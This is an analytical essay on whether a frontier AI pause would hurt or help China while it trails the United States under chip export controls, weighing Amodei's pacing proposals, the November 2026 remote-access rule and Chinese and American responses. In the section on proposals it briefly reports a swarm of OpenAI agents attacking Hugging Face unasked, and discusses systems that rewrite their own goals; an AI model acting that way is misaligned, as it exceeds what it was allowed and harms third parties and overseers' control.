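# What a frontier AI pause would cost China while it trails the United States under export controls

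## What a frontier AI pause would stop, and where China stands under export controls

China trains the second-strongest AI models in the world. Its developers have less computing power than their American rivals, and American law limits the chips they may buy and, since November 2026, the chips they may rent abroad. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a pause would be an agreed halt or limit on developing more capable ones. No pause is in force, but some of the most prominent people in American AI argued for slower development during the second half of 2026. If that led to an international agreement, China would enter it in second place. How much China would lose depends on what has to stop and on how it would have fared without the agreement.

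### Training, inference and compute

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training finds good values for them. The developer runs text, images and code through the model while a program measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats for weeks or months. Developers call this first large stage pretraining. In later stages, they reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. Inference means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The developer pays for a training run once, but inference adds costs each time a customer uses the model.

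Both consume compute, the computing power of AI chips. Compute can be measured as a stock (the number of chips installed) or as work done, in FLOP, which are single floating-point operations such as one multiplication. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers. A developer that ran 750 of them for ninety days at 40% of peak speed would get 750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or a little over 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a tenth of what outside analysts think went into GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023. American law now sets its threshold for renting at about 750 of these chips.

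Chips matter because more compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models. Dario Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points to more than a decade of evidence for this pattern, known as "scaling laws". Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, named chips and the tools to make them as the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The hardware gap is large. An analysis that Anthropic cites, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, puts the computing capacity of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

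Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for the controls, so its claims about their importance warrant some caution. Chinese models trail American ones by only about six months, according to researchers' estimates in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report. That gap is hard to explain if compute decides everything. Anthropic responds that some of the compute behind those models is American, either smuggled in or rented through foreign data centres.

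The same chip can train a model or serve customers, so nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether a data centre is breaking a ban on training. Nor can they tell whether a Chinese company renting the data centre is building a frontier model or running an online shop.

### What has been proposed

Calls to pause AI go back at least to an open letter of 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach anybody much about the dangers. He now supports slowing down, but still not pausing. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing the frontier" and linked to an open letter on the subject that AI company employees had published in July. Amodei made the proposal because AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he and others call recursive self-improvement, and because over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's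 agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

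Amodei also wanted China to stay behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed: restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. These measures are tied to his case for slower development, because he reasons that American companies would use up some of their lead by going slowly. If the nearest Chinese rival is six months behind, they can take some weeks for testing and stay in first place, and if the controls push the rival further back, they can take longer.

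The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November and set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe what these would mean in practice. A company would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, not only before selling it. State agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before its maker could use it to improve later models. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards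 had not kept up.

Anthropic is trying a weaker version on itself, with a planned wait of 14 days instead of 60 to 90, and it has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The essay also restates the earlier position on China more forcefully. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres.

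None of this is a pause in the sense defined above. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. His rules would bind American companies and affect China mainly through the chip controls. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. An international pause would fall somewhere between these proposals, and its drafters would have to choose what it stops. A training-only pause, for instance, would stop large training runs but leave chip making, deployment and most research unrestricted. The drafters would also have to choose between a standstill, in which every party stops where it is, and a common ceiling, which parties below it could still advance to reach.

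Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in a pause. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing responded by complaining about fearmongering, according to NDTV Profit. AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change once Democrats take both houses in January 2027, though a bill would still have to get past a sceptical White House.

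### The export controls from 2022 to early 2026

Unlike the pause, the export controls are already in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began them in October 2022, when it required licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slower chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those too. Because Chinese companies could buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, the revised rules also covered companies anywhere in the world with headquarters in China, along with shipments to some forty countries. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, as well as more chip-making tools and a long list of Chinese firms.

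In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

American policy on selling chips directly to China changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing such applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes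 a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair, but the fits and starts matter here because anyone estimating what China would lose from a pause has to guess what American policy would be without one, and a guess made in December 2025 would have looked poor by November 2026.

Meanwhile Chinese companies had found that they could rent advanced chips they were unable to buy. The rule of October 2023 forbade exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover selling such an entity time on chips that stayed in Malaysia. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's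 largest importers of advanced AI chips. By October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented foreign data centres supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22%. If that is right, nearly half of China's AI compute came through channels that Washington wanted to close. The smuggling figure deserves less trust, though, because smuggling is inherently hard to measure.

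### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, his administration moved to curb China's renting of AI chips (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of compute. The same rule covers companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, the figure that The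 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. By the earlier calculation, a company just under the threshold could train a model well short of GPT-4 in three months, though it could still serve many customers.

BIS adds together data centres that are linked and share work, so splitting an order between sites does not avoid the threshold. The control also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so using a middleman does not avoid it either. It can also apply to chips that are already installed. An operator in Johor that starts renting its existing servers to a Chinese developer above the threshold needs American permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

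Anyone shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil needs a licence, whoever the final user is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are filed. BIS also tightened the rules on how chip designers from countries it does not trust can have advanced chips made at foreign plants.

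Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which pick what a shopper or social-media user sees next. This exemption may be the weak point, because Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest Chinese tenants in Malaysia, run shops and video feeds and also build advanced models. An applicant has to show that a data centre does only harmless commercial work, and American officials will judge case by case. Operators who already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or drop those customers.

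BIS maintains that the 2023 wording always covered renting, though data centres had not read it that way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to regulate it. A data-centre operator with enough money at stake might use this to challenge BIS's interpretation in court.

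The rule is still in effect, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, and BIS is taking comments until mid-January. Beijing has threatened countermeasures, as CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* reported, and Singapore has opened talks with Washington about how officials will apply the rule. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20% on the first day, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Within days, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai firm that provides Alibaba with infrastructure, gave up a deposit to get out of a $49 million land deal. These reactions show that investors expect licences to be hard to get, but they are not yet evidence that Chinese developers have less compute.

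Enforcement is thin but growing. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have twenty by the end of 2026. Mint also reports that people in the industry expect some small operators with only Chinese customers to now find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China.

### How to count what a pause would cost

The effects of a pause on China fall into four groups: what China would forgo, what it would keep, what it would gain relative to the United States, and what risk it would avoid. Each has to be compared with what would happen without an agreement, when American companies carry on, the November rule applies, and Chinese developers do what they can with the chips they have. A fairer world, such as one without export controls, is the wrong baseline because China would not have that world even without the pause. Chinese officials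 would no doubt prefer it, though, and that preference affects what they would ask for in return for signing.

A pause would require China to give up the models it would otherwise have trained beyond the limit, along with any money, scientific progress or military use they would have brought. China would lose nothing by giving up a model it lacked the chips to train. The rented data centres in Malaysia also do not count as a loss from the pause, because China stands to lose them with or without an agreement. If American negotiators offered to restore them in exchange for a pause, they would count as a gain.

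What China would keep depends on the terms of the pause. If the pause covered only training, China would keep its chip factories, its existing models and AI Plus, the government's August 2025 programme to spread AI through industry, services and administration.

Of all the entries, China's gain relative to the United States depends most on what would happen without a pause. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones today, and a pause would keep them there. If the chip rules would otherwise widen the gap to twelve months, the pause leaves China six months closer than it would have been. If Chinese developers would instead have narrowed the gap to two months, the pause leaves them four months further behind. All these numbers except today's gap are invented, but much of the disagreement about a pause is over whether the gap would otherwise grow or shrink,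 and by how much. The *Journal*'s reporters expect it to widen under the new rule.

A pause would reduce the risk to China of accidents, misuse and loss of control from both American and Chinese models, since a swarm of agents loose on the internet would spread across borders. Only the reduction in risk counts as a benefit, because existing models would keep running. A pause would also add the risk of breakout, in which a party resumes forbidden development secretly or without warning, and this offsets some of the benefit.

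These entries are measured in months of lead, yuan and the probability of a disaster, which cannot be added together, so two people can agree on every entry and still disagree about whether China should sign. The comparison will also change, because by the end of February 2027 Washington will have begun to decide which Chinese tenants may stay in Malaysia. If it grants many licences, a world without a pause would look much better to Beijing.

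## The case that a pause would hold China in second place

Many of the Chinese commentators who answered Amodei's September essay thought that slowing down would keep China behind. They had his plan for pacing in mind, not an international pause, but the argument carries over. No single commentator set it out in full. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The country that calls for the halt is ahead when it calls for it.
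2. The halt stops training but leaves the chip controls in force.
3. Whoever holds the frontier gains economic and military advantages that last.
4. So the country behind pays more for the halt than the country ahead.

A pause would take away China's chance to overtake the United States, while the United States would give up the opportunity to extend its lead. Export controls would make this worse for China. It would have trouble buying chips during the pause and American companies would not, so their advantage in chips could grow. If the advantages of being at the frontier last, China could not simply make up the lost ground afterwards.

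Amodei supplied much of the evidence for this reading. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his prediction that his measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports his condition that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China.

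In an editorial of 13 September, the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, combined these passages to accuse Amodei of wanting to grip China by the neck first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) reposted it in Chinese as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The editorial's argument is stronger than the complaint that a freeze would preserve today's gap. If the controls first stretched a six-month gap to eighteen months, and Washington then offered a standstill, China would be agreeing to stay eighteen months behind. Amodei proposes roughly this order of events, though his stated reason is to buy time for testing.

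### What officials said

The Foreign Ministry responded more mildly than the editorials and said less about slowing down. On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's proposal, support for it from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, and the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would slow down or whether anyone should.

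In Chinese, his answer looks even less like a rejection of a slowdown. 朱 and 王 (2026), reporting for the state broadcaster CCTV in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, write that he condemned "threat narratives" and describe the question as being about American companies calling China's AI a threat. They do not mention slowing down. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, took him to be criticising both the slowdown and the proposed curbs on Chinese companies. The question covered both, so either reading is possible.

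Guo returned to the subject the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him saying that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. On this account, he is disputing who sets the rules. OhmyNews interprets the wider Chinese response the same way, as an objection to American companies setting the limit on the pace of AI development rather than to the limit itself.

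Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sees AI as an arena of great-power rivalry and came closer to the second-place argument. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that, in an essay published the same weekend as Amodei's, he accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. But in the same essay he asked for closer supervision at home of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and both civil and military applications, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

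A harsher remark from China's Commerce Ministry probably belongs to another dispute. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. But four days before the essay appeared, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the ministry responded the next day. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) places the ministry's complaint about an American AI "monopoly" in that exchange.

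### State media and the experts they quoted

China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, openly made the charge of containment. Its editorial of 14 September called the three American executives' position a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The editors argued that Washington was turning to software because Chinese companies had built competitive models despite its restrictions on hardware (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*). The word "coordinated" goes too far, because Altman and Musk publicly backed pacing but did not publicly endorse the measures against China, as OhmyNews notes.

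Both newspapers also complained that Amodei was shutting China out. The Global Times editorial warned that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and then asked for cooperation wherever neither country could manage the consequences alone. Inviting China to the talks would answer this complaint but not the second-place argument, because a pause negotiated with full Chinese participation would still leave China second.

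The experts who spoke to the Global Times over the following days were blunter. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thought a leader finding it harder to stay ahead would want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington and wanted the large economies to coordinate.

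The cost of complying with a slowdown could also hold back followers. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that safety tests and outside audits would slow later entrants more than established companies, which can absorb the cost. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, describes this as turning a short-term lead into lasting institutional barriers. That seems plausible for a start-up such as Moonshot, but much less so for Alibaba, which could presumably pay auditors about as easily as Anthropic can. The argument also depends on the rules raising compliance costs, and a simple ban on large training runs might add very little.

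Much of the rest concerns motive. Global Times reporters point out that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company had committed to enormous compute purchases. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that Anthropic is losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-source models and wants to protect itself. Even if all of this is true, a mutual halt could still leave China better off. Motive matters more to whether Beijing could trust the Americans to keep an agreement, which is the point of Ma's prediction. By December, both Amodei and Altman had said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman added that this had hurt OpenAI competitively. Those are the companies' own accounts, but they are some evidence against the claim that nobody would slow down.

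State newspapers choose their experts, so unanimity among those experts is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists think. But other observers report the same suspicion. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told the Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). He thinks Beijing sees the calls for a pause as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, however, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume, and pointed to China's newly updated safety framework.

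Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote a blog post on 13 September that spread widely. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of it. Liu feared a future in which Anthropic permanently controlled the most advanced AI and everyone else had only weak systems, and he compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also expected AI to match or overtake him at his own speciality within a year, but he kept working on AI because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. A halt that bound everyone would remove that reason to continue, though Liu does not ask for one and would probably not accept one that left Anthropic permanently ahead.

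### Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan in Hong Kong

The researchers who spoke at a governance forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay were more specific about which limits they would accept. Kanchwala relays the South China Morning Post's account of the session in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, called development "paramount" and did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry. But he would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their original design or rewrite their own goals.

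Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. After Xi and Trump's September summit, their governments had announced a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, but Kanchwala says its current status is unclear. Gong wanted the two sides to make the channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

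These proposals would bind developers very differently. Gao's restriction would keep some systems from being built or used, and would apply to the leader as much as to the follower if both governments adopted it. Gong's reporting rule would not stop anything in advance, because a regulator would learn of an accident only after it happened. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who chaired the discussion, said companies may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits set for it. This difficulty affects Gao's proposal in particular. A regulator who took it seriously would have to leave a safety margin, and with a wide enough margin Gao's restriction would start to resemble the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants.

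Neither proposal would hold China in second place, since ordinary training could continue under both. These men's objections are therefore compatible with quite a lot of regulation, and are weak evidence that Chinese experts see every limit on frontier AI as containment.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits Amodei better than it fits the American government. Trump rejected the slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The experts in Qi's article saw the same urge to contain China in both positions. But Johnson thinks a halt would help China because he is worried about a moratorium that China ignores, whereas Ma is worried about a slowdown meant mainly for China and thinks it would hurt the country. Neither claim shows what would happen if both countries stopped.

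Amodei's forecast is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he wants to freeze the ranking. If he is right that the controls would widen the American lead over the next few years, the United States would forgo that extra lead if both countries paused now, which may be part of why he opposes a pause. The Global Times has a stronger case against his actual plan, under which Americans slow down a little while the controls slow China down a lot, than it would have against a mutual pause.

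A pause would not require the chip controls to stay, and Beijing could make their removal a condition of signing, though the November rule suggests that it would struggle to get this. Most of the harm from the controls would occur even without a pause. According to The News International, some analysts already regard the controls as one-sided pacing forced on China. If they are right, a mutual halt would place American companies under a restraint that China already faces. During the halt, American companies could use extra chips to serve more customers but could not legally use them to produce a stronger model. The controls would hurt China most when training resumed, if American companies had stockpiled hardware during the halt.

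The third premise, about lasting advantage, is the least certain. Commercially, second place has been tolerable. In the first week of September, Chinese models handled about 57 of the 115 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to competing models. OhmyNews reports that they had been ahead of American models there for nineteen weeks. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than a bank or an army would, so these figures don't measure the whole market. The Chinese commentators did not argue the military half of the premise in detail.

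If leading at the frontier brings lasting advantages, that also gives China a reason to accept a pause, because its worst outcome is a race in which the United States pulls further ahead. A mutual pause would prevent that for as long as it held. Supporters of the second-place argument usually don't compare a pause with the alternative, an open race that China would enter with less compute.

Without a pause, the six-month gap in the earlier invented example either shrinks to two months or grows to twelve. If the chance that it shrinks is p, the expected gap is 2p + 12(1 − p), or 12 − 10p months, which equals six when p is 0.6. If only the length of the gap mattered, a pause that held the gap at six months would therefore weaken China's relative position only if Chinese developers had a better than 60% chance of narrowing it under the present controls.

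Beijing may care more about taking first place than about the average gap, which would make the containment argument somewhat stronger. A standstill removes a follower's small chance of overtaking, however narrow the gap, but it also removes the leader's chance of a decisive lead. Suppose that in an open race China had a 10% chance of a decisive lead and the United States had a 30% chance. A lasting halt would remove both chances, so China should prefer the race only if it valued winning more than three times as much as it feared an American victory. These percentages are also made up, and a temporary halt would only postpone the contest, possibly on worse terms for China if the hardware gap had grown by then. Still, anyone who shares Liu Shengyu's fear of permanent American control should give a lot of weight to the 30% chance of an American victory.

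Supporters of the argument therefore need a reason to think that China would catch up in an open race, and they have one. Qi cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and says that models from the two countries have traded places at the top of various benchmarks since early 2025. He also quotes JPMorgan's analysts, who found this summer's Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier but thought that the United States still led. However, a percentage gap on tests does not show how many months China is behind, and it can shrink simply because the best models are all nearing the maximum score.

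More importantly, these assessments describe what Chinese developers managed before the rule of November 2026, while they could still rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad. In September, before the rule, China Daily's editors wrote that American restrictions had failed. If Washington now cuts off most of that compute, Chinese developers will have to keep pace with much less hardware, and a race without a pause looks worse for China than it did in September. A Chinese government that expected this would want a pause early, while the gap was still six months.

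## The case that a pause would give China time to catch up

Americans who want to stay ahead have a reason to refuse a pause if Beijing has a reason to want one early. Chinese developers match each American model about half a year after it appears, and by then American companies have built a better one. If American companies stopped while Chinese companies could keep advancing to the same level, the lead would shrink every month until it was gone. Meanwhile, Chinese factories would keep making chips, and Chinese researchers would have time to work out how American companies built their best models. When training resumed, China would have equally good models and more hardware than before the pause.

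The United States would also give up any further lead its export controls would have produced. Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if Washington and its allies stop distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anyone who believes this will see a pause as a bad trade while the lead is only six months, especially if Washington has just tightened the controls.

A long pause would be worse on this view, because chip-making takes years to build up. Immersion lithography systems print the circuits of advanced chips, and China imported about 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chip-making within a decade, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft. Brown wants to cut off the imports to keep the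 American advantage into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an agreed slowdown, would spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the imports continued, a slowdown that long could give China about the time it needs to catch up in chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each adds a little over three months to the lead. If China cut the ratio from 16 to 8 during a pause, it would be about three months closer when development resumed. To do that, it would have to double its stock of chips if the American stock stayed the same, or triple it if the American stock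 grew by half.

### What Bessent and Johnson said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's first essay. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he added that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

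On the same day, in Dallas, Bessent argued that China could never overtake the United States because its companies only copy American models. He compared distillation to copying someone's homework over their shoulder, which never earns a higher mark (El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026)). It is hard to hold both positions, because a country that can only copy cannot pull away from the country it copies. If Bessent was right in Dallas, an American halt would at worst let China draw level.

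House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told CNN's Jake Tapper that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium and warned that losing the American edge would have serious consequences for national security. He was content for companies to slow down voluntarily. He rejected a transnational agency but left some room for a deal between the American and Chinese governments. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him saying that Trump and Xi need to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another".

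The argument predates this autumn's dispute. Amodei himself told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

Newspaper versions of the argument explain in more detail how a pause would help China. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) argues that a slower United States would give Chinese labs time to improve their models, perfect their chips and expand abroad, where millions of users would test their systems. But like Sacks and Johnson, the article assumes that China would keep its current pace.

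### Refusal, cheating and lawful catch-up

American opponents of a pause often combine three claims: that China would not join, that it would join and cheat, and that it would join, comply and still gain ground. All three are arguments for Washington to reject a pause, but only the third concerns what China would lose under an agreement that both countries honoured.

If China refuses, there is no agreement, and the United States could lose ground only by pausing alone. Bessent offered no evidence for his prediction that China would refuse. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed that American negotiators ask Beijing whether it was open to pacing. It cited a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that said talks would require the two sides to separate genuine security threats from competition, and Washington to show that any rules would also bind American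 companies. A government that intended to refuse everything might also set conditions, but negotiators can at least test these.

Washington has not tested them very hard. By November Bessent was promoting a dialogue with China that would cover the testing of new models before release, but ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the proposal contains no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has offered the other a halt, so nobody can say with much confidence which of them would refuse one.

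If China cheated on a pause, how much it gained would depend on how long inspectors took to notice. Americans have some reason for suspicion, because their security agencies think Beijing may have known about the distillation of American models. But the Chinese companies they accuse had signed no treaty, and the accusation is little evidence of whether inspectors could find a large training run.

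Whether Chinese developers could lawfully catch up depends on what the agreement allows. Under a common ceiling, they could train models up to the American level. Under a standstill they could not, so they could gain only by accumulating chips and methods during the pause and using them after it ended. If the standstill were permanent, they would never be allowed to use those chips to train a better frontier model.

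The three claims also undermine one another. If China would gain by complying, it has a reason to join, and it would risk losing that gain if inspectors caught it cheating. Anyone who says both that a pause would benefit China and that China would refuse to join has to explain why it would refuse. Beijing might expect to win the race anyway, or might not trust American companies to stop. The simplest explanation is that the pause they have in mind is an American halt that China does not join.

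### Slowing down alone

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the most developed analysis of that case, finds that a slowdown would help China less than an American hawk might expect. It tests two kinds of American slowdown. In one, companies accept limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, they keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety tests.

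ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without what it calls drafting, after the cyclist who rides behind another to save effort. Chinese developers draft by distilling American models, adopting methods that American labs have already proven, and buying training data once it is a few months old and cheaper. If American labs held their models back for another six months, Chinese labs would go roughly six months longer without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automation would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

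These are rough estimates. The figure for distillation rests on little evidence, and the author thinks the usual seven-month gap understates the American lead by about two months, because American labs keep their best models internal for longer. The result also bears on a mutual pause. If American companies accepted the same limits either way, an agreement that also bound Chinese developers could hardly help those developers more than one that left them free, unless Washington gave China chips in exchange for signing. The analysis does not cover a complete American halt lasting years, in which Chinese developers who kept training would eventually take the lead, even without newer American models to learn from.

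### The replies

Opponents of a pause have their strongest case against a halt by the United States alone. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that the senator's proposal would trade away American leadership. That complaint has some force until China accepts similar limits, because an American statute cannot bind DeepSeek.

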